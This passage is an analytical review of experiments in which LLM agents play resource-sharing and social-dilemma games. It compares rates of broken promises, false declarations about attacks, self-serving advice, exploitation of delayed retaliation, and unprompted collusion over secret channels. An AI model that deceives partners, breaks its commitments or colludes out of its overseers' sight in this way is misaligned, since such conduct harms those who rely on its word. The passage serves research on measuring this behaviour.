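Overall, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations. Model averages ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference. The next table covers the three-player fishing game. Its figures are percentages of all situations, including those where a given type of deviation was impossible.

| Model | Win-win | Altruistic | Sabotaging | All departures | Kept to the announcement despite a win-win option |
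|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 4 | 14 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65 | 4 | 14 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64 | 4 | 14 | 82 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 4 | 44 | 77 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 4 | 14 | 76 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 11 | 4 | 48 | 64 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 | 4 | 14 | 55 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 4 | 30 | 52 | 35 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 4 | 29 | 42 | 50 |

The models that departed from their announcements most often were mainly the ones that calculated best. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took nearly every chance to catch more without destroying the lake. DeepSeek-v3.2 departed from its announcements less often overall, but most of its departures benefited no one.

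"Sabotaging" is a harsh name for some of these choices. It covers catches that push the total over the limit, but also taking fewer fish than announced when the lake was already safe, since the player then earns less without helping the lake. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced 2 fish and the others 7, which together would have reached the limit exactly. It took none because the others might take more than 7.

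The class also seems to include departures that have no effect. For example, if the other two players announced 5 fish each, the lake is lost whatever the third one does. Shi and colleagues set such cases aside in their worked example, but the four classes in their results add up to the full rate of departures, so they must have counted these cases somewhere among the four.

The public goods game is a better test of whether agents break promises in ways that hurt others, because every profitable deviation there reduces the group's total. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their announcements in this way, the same rate as a player that always contributes nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42% to 49% of situations, depending on group size, and Qwen3-30B never did.

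### What the 56.6% measures

The headline figure has a surprisingly high benchmark. Imagine a player that never looks at its own announcement. In a game with two options, its choice will differ from the announcement half the time, because Shi and colleagues assign each option equally often. In a game with six options, it will differ five times out of six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so the average is

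(1/2 + 5/6) / 2 = 2/3

GPT-5-mini's rate is 66.7% at every group size, the same as that of a player that ignores its own announcements. The average across models is 10 points lower, so the models as a group gave their announcements some weight, though not much.

The models had little reason to give the announcements much weight. The experimenters wrote them, so no model had chosen to promise anything. The prompt states that the model announced a certain catch, but nothing in the rules makes this important, and they end with an instruction to maximize its payout. A model that takes 5 fish after being assigned an announcement of 1 is following its instructions. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that all models would face identical situations, and they expect that models willing to depart from these would also break promises of their own. They may be right, but a model could treat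 promises it chose to make differently, and the experiment can't detect this.

Some departures from a promise help preserve the lake. In the worked example, two players announce 4 fish each and the third announces 2. If all three keep their promises, they catch 10 fish and the lake collapses. If the third player takes 1 instead, the lake survives. This departure counts towards the 56.6% in the same way as one that makes the lake collapse.

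On the other hand, the win-win label can make a deviation look safer than it is. The model played only against announcements, not other models, so nobody else could break a promise at the same time. Suppose three players each announce that they will take 0 fish. Each can calculate that the lake will survive if it takes 5 and the others take none, but if all three take 5, the total of 15 destroys the lake. Each deviation would still count as win-win. Agents running on the same model, as in GovSim's main experiment, might well all reason this way.

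The game also has only one round, so a player that breaks a promise loses nothing later. The experiment shows what models do with a non-binding announcement when nothing else encourages them to honor it, but its rates of broken promises are weak evidence of how often agents in a repeated fishery would break an agreement.

### Promises broken without comment

Shi and colleagues also measured how often a model mentions that it is breaking a promise. They had GPT-5.1 read the explanation that came with each of 20,428 departures and score it from 1 to 5. An explanation scores 1 if it does not mention the announcement and 2 if it mentions the announcement but not the departure. It scores 3 if it acknowledges the change in neutral language, 4 if it uses words such as "lie" or "betray", and 5 if it includes reasoning about strategy, such as what the others can observe.

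About half of the explanations scored 1. A typical one is from GPT-5-nano, which had announced 1 fish while the others had announced none. It calculated that it could take 5 without risking collapse and did not mention its announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective optimization, not deliberate deception.

Shi and colleagues also state that this holds for the majority of models, but that depends on which scores count as unaware. Scores of 1 and 2 make up more than half of the departures for only four of the nine models: GPT-5-nano (89%), GPT-5-mini (85%), Qwen3-30B (70%) and DeepSeek-v3.2 (56%). For Qwen3-235B they make up 21%. The claim holds for all nine models if a score of 3 also counts as unaware, but Shi and colleagues call that level "implicit awareness".

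A missing comment is weak evidence about what a model considered, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning and some developers filter the reasoning they release. The top score is just as hard to interpret. The cautious Claude Sonnet 4.5 response described above, which took no fish because the others might take more than they had announced, received a 5. The scale may therefore measure how much a model writes about announcements, but it does not distinguish deceit from caution.

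### Promises that agents write themselves

A second study by the same group removes two of the main limitations. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of game and model. In each round, each agent first writes a private plan. The agents then announce their intentions one after another, and each one sees all the announcements before choosing its action. After the round, they see who did what and rate how much they trust each of the others, and these ratings go into their next private plan.

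The agents now have a reputation to lose, and their promises are their own. In the fishing game, where five agents can safely catch 15 fish, the results were:

| Model | Promises broken | First round | Last round | Broken promises that the private plan had announced | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 86% | 71% | 54% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 95% | 41% | 89% | 1.15 |
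| Llama-4-Maverick | 10% | 31% | 7% | 28% | 2.05 |

GPT-5.2's rate is not far below the 76% to 83% that Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models reached with assigned announcements. It was still unreliable when it wrote its own promises and met the same partners again. Claude Opus 4.6 became more reliable with experience, and Llama-4-Maverick mostly kept its promises from the start.

The same models behaved quite differently in other games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in the game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, while Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.6% of its promises in the bar game. How often a model breaks promises in one game is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another, including a renewable fishery.

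The wording of the prompts may have encouraged deception. The prompt for an agent's private plan contains separate questions about what it intends to do and what it will say in public, along with a note that nobody else will see the plan. The prompt for the agent's move calls for its "ACTUAL" action and includes a reminder that the choice is private. This might well suggest to a model that its words and actions are supposed to differ. Llama-4-Maverick received the same prompts, but its words and actions seldom differed, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

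Not every broken promise in this experiment is a betrayal. An agent that speaks early may promise to catch 4 fish, hear announcements that add up to more than 15, and cut its catch to 2. This counts as a broken promise, even though the agent didn't plan to break it. Almost half of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the fishing game were unplanned, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many of these were catches above the promised amount and how many were below it.

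### Far fewer broken promises in a public goods game

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. Its agents also write their own messages, in a 20-round public goods game where each agent has 20 tokens per round. Some versions add channels, managers and elections. Across all the experiments, agents running on Qwen Plus made 143 promises of a specific contribution and broke about 19 (13.3%). Seyedin and colleagues describe this as roughly ten times the rate of any other model. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3.

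Seyedin and colleagues detect broken promises by comparing an agent's stated contribution with its actual one. If the message contains a number, software extracts it. If the message only implies a level of generosity, GPT-4o-mini sorts it into high, medium or low, which the researchers convert to 17.5, 11 or 3.5 tokens. They count the promise as broken if the two amounts differ by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25% of the stated amount. An agent that promises 20 tokens and gives 16 has kept its word by this standard.

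The rate of broken promises is higher when implied promises are counted. Qwen Plus reached 33.5% in groups that could send only public messages. In versions with a manager who could punish, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 4.2% to 11.3%, depending on who could see the punishments, and the remaining four models stayed between 0% and 4.3%. Some of the extra cases may not be real broken promises. An agent that writes warmly about cooperation and contributes 10 of its 20 tokens can be recorded as breaking a promise to contribute 17.5, even though it never made one. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is noisy for implied promises.

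The agents were worse at keeping private bargains. In versions with elections, they could offer each other favors for votes. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace in full, both sides kept only 18%, while the voter broke 39% and the manager 33%. Agents that were honest in public about their contributions were evidently not all honest in private deals, though the two kinds of promise also differ in what an agent gains by breaking them.

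### False declarations about attacks

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies declarations in a harsher setting. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini build up industry and military strength, and can attack their neighbors in a network. Polluting industry and some military forces use up a shared stock called the biosphere. If it runs out, everyone loses. The agents are falsely told that they can restore the stock, which can only shrink or stay the same.

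In some versions of the game, each agent can declare which neighbor it will attack in the next turn, or that it will attack nobody. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agent then did. They found that 44% of the declarations were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% were false when it said that lying was allowed.

These figures include some harmless falsehoods, such as threats of attack that the agent doesn't carry out. They also include cases where an agent names one target and attacks another. The closest match to a broken promise of restraint is what Bhandary and colleagues call a backstab, a promise of peace followed by an attack. Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, but that total includes threats. If agents seldom promised peace, they might have broken much more than 2% of those promises.

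A declaration may also be false because the agent honestly changed its plan. The agent declares its target one turn ahead, and other attacks may change which neighbor is worth attacking before it acts. The comparison cannot distinguish a changed plan from an intention to mislead.

### Why the rates are so far apart

| Study | Who wrote the promise | What counted as breaking it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
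| Shi and colleagues, one round | experimenters | any difference | 29% to 68%, by model |
| Shi and colleagues, ten rounds of fishing | agents | any difference | 10% to 74%, by model |
| Seyedin and colleagues | agents | more than 5 tokens or 25% | 13.3% for Qwen's explicit promises, far lower for others |
| Bhandary and colleagues | agents | a different target, or attacking instead of not attacking (or the reverse) | 44%, or 65% with permission to lie |

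Part of the difference comes from how the studies count broken promises. In both studies by Shi and his coauthors, a fisherman who promises to take 3 fish and takes 2 has broken a promise. Seyedin and colleagues allow a margin that covers most small adjustments. They also count only messages that contain a promise, so an agent can avoid being counted as breaking one by staying vague. In the ten-round games, agents can't avoid committing themselves, because each has to announce a specific action in every round.

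The two games may also have given agents different reasons to lie. In the public goods game, a false promise helps an agent only if it persuades others to contribute more, since keeping tokens is profitable whatever anyone has said. An agent that intends to contribute nothing could say so, or say nothing. Grok 3 did roughly this when it could neither talk nor be punished by a manager. It contributed in only 16% of rounds, yet Seyedin and colleagues report a deception rate of just 0.9%. In the fishing game, agents can use the announcements to judge how many fish the others will leave, so an agent might understate its planned catch, hoping to make the others less cautious, or overstate it, hoping to scare them off.

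The studies also had few models in common, and the three that compared several models found large differences between them. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the counting rule, the game or the models. The simplest way to find out would be to rescore the fishing games with a margin of one fish.

### Whether broken promises use up the resource

The ten-round fishing game offers the most direct evidence. Llama-4-Maverick's agents kept 90% of their promises, and the lowest payoff any of them received in a round was 1. Since a collapse gives everyone 0, their lake apparently never collapsed in 200 rounds. However, the same table lists a highest payoff of 6, which is more fish than anyone could catch, so it contains at least one error. Claude Opus 4.6's agents broke 54% of their promises. Given that their payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to 3, the published average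 and standard deviation imply that they got nothing a little over half the time, presumably mostly because the lake had collapsed.

Honesty and preservation appear strongly linked, but the comparison covers only three models. The caution of Llama-4-Maverick's agents may also explain their success better than their honesty does. They caught about 2 each when 3 each would have been safe, so they could probably have broken many more promises without losing the lake.

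The mixed groups help to separate the two. From the payoffs that Shi and colleagues publish, one can work out how much each group earned as Claude agents replaced Llama agents:

| Claude agents | Llama agents | Average payoff, Claude | Average payoff, Llama | Group total, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | 2.05 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.58 | 2.08 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.80 | 1.79 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.49 | 1.58 | 10.6 |
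| 4 | 1 | 2.10 | 1.43 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.15 | – | 5.8 |

(Where one agent differed from the other four, the figures come from runs in which it spoke first.)

A single Claude agent among four Llama agents had a deception rate of 77%, while the Llama agents kept their promises. The group earned more than it would have without the Claude agent, and the Llama agents lost nothing, because the Claude agent caught fish that they would have left in the lake. This is the win-win deviation from the one-round study, but with real partners. As the number of Claude agents rose, the Llama agents earned less and less, but the group's total catch dropped sharply only when all the agents were Claude agents and all of them broke promises.

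Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the promises. Claude agents may aim for larger catches than Llama agents do, and they might have caught just as much without announcements. Shi and colleagues did not run the games with announcements disabled.

In other games, agents can break most of their promises and still earn a lot. When five Llama agents shared a restaurant bill, they broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned almost the maximum for the group. But a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while each of the others earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the models treat announcements. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, then shared the bill for their expensive ones. In a fishing game, an agent that relied on others' promises in this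 way would leave fish for them to take.

In the attack game, agents preserved more of the biosphere even when they lied more. When agents could make declarations, the average share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 26% to 42%, and the share of runs in which it ran out fell from 40% to 7%. Permission to lie raised the average share left from 40% to 46%. Bhandary and colleagues found that giving agents a record of how truthful each neighbor had been raised that share from 40% to 54% but hardly changed how often they lied.

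When declarations were introduced, the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Fewer survivors use less of the stock, which could account for much of what was saved. The declarations were also about attacks, not how much of the stock an agent would use, so these results are not evidence that lying protects a shared resource.

In the public goods experiments, by contrast, groups with more deception contributed less often, though these experiments also did not isolate the effect of promises. Seyedin and colleagues ran groups of five different models without a manager. The group without Qwen Plus had a deception rate of 4.0%, and its agents contributed something in 99.5% of rounds. In the five groups that included Qwen Plus, the deception rate was between 7.0% and 14.4%, and agents contributed in 80.5% to 90.0% of rounds. Qwen Plus was the least honest model and one of the least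 generous, so the others may have been reacting to its low contributions rather than its false promises. When it played with four Claude agents, the deception rate was 2.0% and agents contributed in 99.5% of rounds.

An agent that takes 20 tons of fish after promising to take 10 depletes the lake by the same amount as one that takes 20 tons without promising anything. The promise adds to the harm only if it led the other agents to take more than they otherwise would have, or if breaking it leads them to stop limiting their catches in later months. To measure this added harm, an experimenter would have to hold the agent's catch constant and change only what it said beforehand.

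## Public, private, delayed and costly messages

In GovSim's chat, a promise reaches all five agents at once, arrives before the next harvest and uses up nothing the agents need. Turning the chat off removes all three features at once. Other experiments have changed one feature at a time, by sending a message to only one agent, delaying when a response takes effect, or making talking use up something the agents need. None of these experiments uses a resource that regrows, but they show that "with communication" can describe very different conditions.

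### Public and private messages in a public goods game

Seyedin and colleagues compared channels in the public goods game that they also used to study broken promises. With five agents, 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6, an agent that contributes cᵢ tokens earns

πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 · (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) / 5

An agent gets back 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, slightly less than the 0.4 tons an agent gets back for each ton it leaves in GovSim's lake. Each agent earns 20 tokens per round if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. The agents are prompted to maximize their own total earnings.

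In the channel comparison, all five agents in a group ran on the same model, and there was no manager to punish them. The groups played without messages, with public messages everyone could read, with private messages to a single recipient, or with both kinds. Each cell of the table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens, with the cooperation rate in brackets. The bottom row averages the six models.

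| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 (100%) | 16.6 (100%) | 20.0 (100%) | 19.9 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 (99.5%) | 10.0 (100%) | 12.4 (100%) | 10.0 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 (97%) | 13.5 (98%) | 15.1 (100%) | 15.1 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 (55.5%) | 3.3 (31.5%) | 15.0 (99.5%) | 18.5 (93%) |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 (4.5%) | 12.2 (77.5%) | 19.0 (95%) | 19.0 (95%) |
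| Qwen Plus | 0.0 (0%) | 1.22 (15.5%) | 5.25 (55.5%) | 5.68 (62%) |
| Average | 5.9 (59%) | 9.5 (70%) | 14.5 (92%) | 14.7 (92%) |

The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed at least one token, so contributing one token counts as much as contributing 20. The rate therefore misses some of the largest effects. Claude's agents cooperated 100% of the time in every version, but they gave half their tokens when there were no messages and all of them when there were public messages. When Gemini's agents had both channels instead of only the public one, their cooperation rate fell from 99.5% to 93%, while their average contribution rose from 15.0 tokens to 18.5.

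Contributions are the better measure because they determine what the group earns. An agent's earnings, calculated from the average contributions, were about 23.6 tokens per round without messages, 25.7 with private messages, and just under 29 with public messages or both kinds. Private messages therefore raised earnings less than half as much as public ones did.

All six models contributed less with private messages than with public ones. Only Gemini contributed less than it had without any messages, so the claim that private messages can be worse than no messages depends on one model. GPT-4o's contributions barely changed from the no-message condition, and the other four models contributed more, with Grok's average rising from 0.4 tokens to 12.2.

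### Two silent baselines that disagree

That claim also depends on which silent groups one uses for comparison. Seyedin and colleagues ran a separate baseline experiment that, by their description, had the same conditions as the silent version of the channel comparison. Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen behaved almost identically in both. The other three models did not:

| Model | Silent groups, baseline experiment | Silent groups, channel comparison |
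|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 (96%) | 5.6 (55.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.44 (64%) | 9.7 (97%) |
| Grok 3 | 1.52 (16%) | 0.4 (4.5%) |

Gemini's rate with private messages was 31.5%, which is 24 points below one of its silent baselines and 64.5 points below the other. The two sets of silent groups differed by 40 points with no intended difference between them, so a 24-point drop could easily have occurred even if private messages had no effect.

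The number of groups was probably smaller than it appears. Seyedin and colleagues state that they ran each set-up for five trials of 20 rounds, although an appendix gives a range of two to five trials. Five trials with five agents would produce 500 decisions, so every cooperation rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, but some rates, such as 55.5% and 31.5%, are not. All 24 rates in the channel comparison are multiples of 0.5%, which is what two trials would produce. If so, each cell in the table is an average over only two groups, and the agents within a group influence one another. Seyedin and colleagues do not report the variation between trials, and they warn that their numbers are point estimates.

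Averaged over the six models, the silent groups behaved similarly in both experiments, with cooperation rates of 63% and 59% and contributions of 7.0 and 5.9 tokens. Public messages raised the average contribution to more than twice either figure, so they helped regardless of which silent group is used as the baseline. For individual models, however, the size of the benefit often depends on the baseline. Public messages raised Gemini's contributions by 3 tokens compared with one baseline and by more than 9 compared with the other.

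### Side deals or fewer readers

Seyedin and colleagues attribute the difference between channels to how agents use them. In their account, private messages enable side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that the agents then follow. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing groups that made deals in private messages with groups that did not.

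Seyedin and colleagues' own results count against the idea that private deals undermined cooperation. If they had, adding a private channel to the public one should have lowered contributions, but the average barely changed, from 14.5 tokens to 14.7. Deals are also unlikely to have undermined cooperation among Gemini agents, which sent only four private messages per 100 decisions across all the experiments and offered no deals under elected managers who drew no salary. A private deal need not be harmful, either. One of the Gemini messages that Seyedin and colleagues classify as a deal offer proposes that both agents contribute more.

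A simpler explanation is that fewer agents read each message. In a group of five where each agent sends one message per round, public messages are read 20 times in total and private ones five times. An agent that receives a private promise still knows nothing about the other three agents' plans, and no agent can tell whether the whole group has heard the same proposal, so a common quota is hard to establish even if everyone is honest.

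Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, observed a failure of this kind in a task where all the agents wanted an agreement. A professor's agent had to find a meeting time for the professor and three, five or seven teaching assistants, who each had their own agent. With the professor's agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4, every run failed when the agents kept a separate memory for each conversation. In some runs, the professor's agent gave different assistants different times for the same meeting. With a memory shared across conversations, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. The agents in the public goods game saw all the messages addressed to them, so they had a milder version of the problem.

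In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of harmful side deals. They gave two members of a cooperative group a secret channel, and report that most of the 19 models they tested then showed some tendency to collude without being asked to. But only one pair had a secret channel, while all the agents in the public goods game could send private messages.

### Knowing that some messages are hidden

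Whether an agent knows that it is missing messages may matter more than how many it reads. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt with one-word messages. An agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag, 3 if it hunts hare, and nothing if it hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare. The researchers varied who could read whose message and whether they told the agents about the restriction. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag in 20 five-round games of each version.

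| Who reads whose word | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Each agent reads those of two neighbors | 5% | 100% |
| One central agent reads all; the rest read only the central agent's | 0% | 80% |

Agents coordinated well with two messages out of three when they did not know about the restriction, but almost never coordinated when they knew about it. El Mir and colleagues conclude that coordination fails because of how the agents reason about hidden information, not because they lack the information itself.

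The versions without the warning also left out the number of players, which complicates the comparison. An agent that reads two words and doesn't know the group's size may assume they came from the whole group. Even when nothing was hidden, changing the prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100%, so the wording itself had an effect. Any doubt is also very damaging in the stag hunt, because one hare hunter ruins the hunt for everybody else. A fishing group can tolerate one agent that takes too much if the others leave enough.

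Still, the agents in the public goods game were in much the same position as the stag hunters who had been told. They knew there were five players and, when messages were private, that they couldn't see most of what the others wrote.

Routing all messages through one agent also makes that agent's honesty more important. In another version, El Mir and colleagues programmed one agent to announce "stag" every time and hunt hare. When every agent could read every message, the other three still chose stag 50% of the time. When the dishonest agent was at the center of a restricted network, they chose stag 13% of the time. With an honest agent at the center and the dishonest one at the edge, they chose it 28% of the time, no lower than the 24% in the same network without a dishonest agent.

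### When the response comes late

A complaint about overfishing restrains an agent only if it arrives in time for the others to act on it before the agent has taken what it wants. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) studied slow responses in a two-player game where the agents exchange no written messages and learn about each other only from their actions.

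The game is a continuous prisoner's dilemma that lasts 60 seconds. Every second, each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent earns 3 points per time step when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner earns 5. A change of action takes effect after a fixed delay, and the partner sees it when it takes effect. The partner's response is then delayed by the same amount.

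An agent that switches to defection can therefore exploit its partner for about the length of the delay before retaliation reaches it. It gains 2 points per second, or about 10 points with a 5-second delay and 40 with a 20-second delay. Nishimoto and colleagues told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximize their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

They ran ten trials for each delay with GPT-5-mini and ten with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured behavior in the last 20 seconds. The results formed a U shape for both models:

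| Delay | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | highest |
| 5 or 10 seconds | much lower |
| 15 or 20 seconds | partly recovered, but still below the level without delay |

Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell as the delay increased. The share of time in which both agents defected hardly changed. Nishimoto and colleagues show the percentages only in a graph.

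In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of "patience", and defected again. The agent had been told about the delay, so it may have exploited the slow response deliberately, but it may also have mistaken slowness for tolerance. The experiment shows agents exploiting the lag in a partner's response, but it doesn't show a fast agent exploiting a slow one, because both agents always had the same delay.

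Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to the timing of retaliation. Their agents usually answered defection with defection but soon returned to cooperation. With moderate delays, one defection led to another, and the two agents took turns exploiting each other. With long delays, these chains developed too slowly to take up much of the game. A simple simulated player that usually copies its partner, but otherwise defects with a probability that grows with the delay, produced the same U shape. The simulation shows that the explanation could work, but two features of the design may also have contributed.

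The first is the length of the game. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, the retaliation takes effect after 40, and the next response takes effect only as the trial ends. A 5-second delay leaves time for about a dozen steps. The second is the agents' memory, which covers the last 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, a defection has dropped out of memory by the time the retaliation appears, so the agents never see the two together. A longer game and a longer memory would show whether cooperation really recovers. All the agents also had the same assigned personality, highly agreeable but not conscientious, which probably made them quick to forgive.

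Slow retaliation would be more dangerous in a fishery because the stock keeps falling before the agents respond. In GovSim, a group that takes 60 tons of fish a month empties the lake in the third month. A catch report that came three months late would therefore arrive after the fish were gone, even if relations between the agents had stayed calm.

### When talking uses up energy

In most of these games, agents can talk as much as they like without paying for it. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made every word cost something. Five agents running on small open models start with a reserve of energy and spend some of it whenever they generate text. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down and can return only if another agent donates energy to it. The cost of a reply is

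C = 0.015 · T · √S

where T is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9.

Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs. In each of 30 rounds they choose from 12 jobs, which give 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Agents that solve the same job split the reward. Before choosing, each agent recommends an action for every agent in the group, including itself, and all of them see the recommendations. Hansen and colleagues ran versions with and without this discussion under a competitive goal (maximize your own energy) and a cooperative one (maximize the group's total), with five runs for each. The upper rows show the average number of rounds each agent remained active.

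| | Competitive, with discussion | Competitive, without | Cooperative, with discussion | Cooperative, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 23.6 |
| Average | 21.8 | 26.6 | 22.4 | 28.6 |
| Job collisions per run | 12.8 | 21.0 | 8.6 | 21.4 |
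| Hard jobs, share of attempts | 38.1% | 20.0% | 36.1% | 22.5% |

Removing discussion kept agents active longer under both goals, and the two largest models benefited most. In the cooperative version, the smaller agents also had less need to rescue the larger ones. Gemma's agent used 29% of its actions for donations with discussion and 13% without it.

This does not mean that the agents gave each other bad advice, because talking itself used energy. That energy can be estimated separately for the three smallest models, because under the competitive goal they were active for all 30 rounds with or without discussion and made practically no donations. Without discussion, their average spending fell from about 124 units per round to 95, and their estimated income (spending multiplied by the published ratio of energy earned to energy spent) fell from roughly 164 units to 156. Discussion thus brought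 in perhaps 8 units per round and used about 29. Both figures are rough, because part of the lower spending may reflect the easier jobs that the agents chose without discussion, and the income ratio varied so much between runs that discussion may have brought in nothing.

Another version of the experiment suggests that the main problem with discussion was its cost. Hansen and colleagues kept the discussion but removed the model's size from the token-price formula, which halved the price of a token for the smallest models and cut it to a third for the largest. No agent shut down in any run, under either goal. However, this change made all text cheaper, including the text agents wrote while solving jobs, so a cleaner test would make only the discussion free.

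Collisions, in which two or more agents choose the same job, rose to about 21 per run when the agents could not talk. Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion plays a vital role in coordination. But groups without discussion also had more active agents left to collide. When the lower token price kept all five agents active for the whole game, groups with discussion had 19.2 collisions under the competitive goal and 20.0 under the cooperative one. Five agents picking among 12 jobs at random for 30 rounds would produce about 21. The recommendations may therefore have done little to prevent collisions, although agents that could easily afford a collision may also have made less effort to avoid one.

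Discussion had a clearer effect on job difficulty. With discussion, agents chose hard jobs considerably more often, even though talking left them with less energy to risk. Hansen and colleagues suggest that discussion helped agents plan, or that agents recommended riskier jobs to others than they would have chosen for themselves. Some advice was also self-serving. Under the competitive goal, agents more often recommended one job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would split the reward among those others.

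### Conversations that do not stop

The agents in the Energy Society had a fixed discussion phase. Without one, honest agents can keep talking long after they have agreed. In Chugh and colleagues' simplest task, one student's agent and one professor's agent had to arrange a single 30-minute meeting. With both running on GPT-5.4, they succeeded in all ten runs but generated an average of 162 messages per run (standard deviation 105), when a few would have been enough. After booking the meeting, the agents kept thanking each other and acknowledging each other's acknowledgments.

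When one of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 19 messages, so the problem depends heavily on the model. It also occurs outside scheduling. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents with email and chat access can fall into conversational loops that consume resources.

Arranging a meeting is not a social dilemma, and the extra messages did not use up anything the agents needed for it. If each message had used up part of a limited reserve, as in the Energy Society, the same exchange of courtesies could have shut the agents down after they had reached a good agreement. This would be a failure of the channel, but in a test that only compared talking groups with silent ones, it would look like evidence that communication harms cooperation.

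A public channel can prevent much of the repetition. For the meeting with five teaching assistants, groups running entirely on GPT-5.4 sent 237 messages per run when the agents wrote to each other individually, and 10 when every message went to the whole group. Their success rate was also higher with the group channel, at 60% instead of 50%. But when the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, success fell from 90% to 80% with the group channel. The channel delivered messages to everyone in the same order, but agents were often still writing a reply when the next message arrived, so they answered proposals that others had already withdrawn. GovSim's chat avoids this because the agents speak one at a time.

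## Messages backed by punishment, authority or contracts

Agreements in GovSim's fishery are not binding. Enforcement penalizes agents for breaking an agreement or makes it impossible to break. Groups with enforcement can usually also talk, but an experiment that introduces both at once can't show which of them helped. To separate their effects, an experimenter needs to compare groups with talk alone, enforcement alone, both, and neither.

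### Talk and punishment among people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared the effects of communication and sanctions among people who shared a resource. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could repeatedly sanction one another but not talk, and a third set talked once and could then sanction one another. The participants imposed any sanctions themselves, without an outside authority.

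In the baseline game, which has neither talk nor punishment, each participant divides a stock of tokens between harvesting the shared resource and an outside job with a fixed wage. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups with 10 tokens per person achieved 37% of the maximum yield, and groups with 25 tokens per person −3%. The negative figure makes sense if the yield is net of the wages that people gave up, in which case these groups would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone.

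Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that allowing communication without any enforcement reduced overharvesting and raised joint payoffs, contrary to what game theory predicts. A 2010 news report on later experiments at Arizona State University and Indiana University is titled *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*. Ostrom's baseline game is static, however, so overharvesting does not shrink the resource for later rounds as it does in GovSim.

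### A manager who can punish

Seyedin and colleagues also gave one of the five agents the role of manager in the public goods game they used to compare channels. Workers see only the group's total contribution, but the manager sees what each agent gave. In each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the punished agent or gives 3 to the rewarded one.

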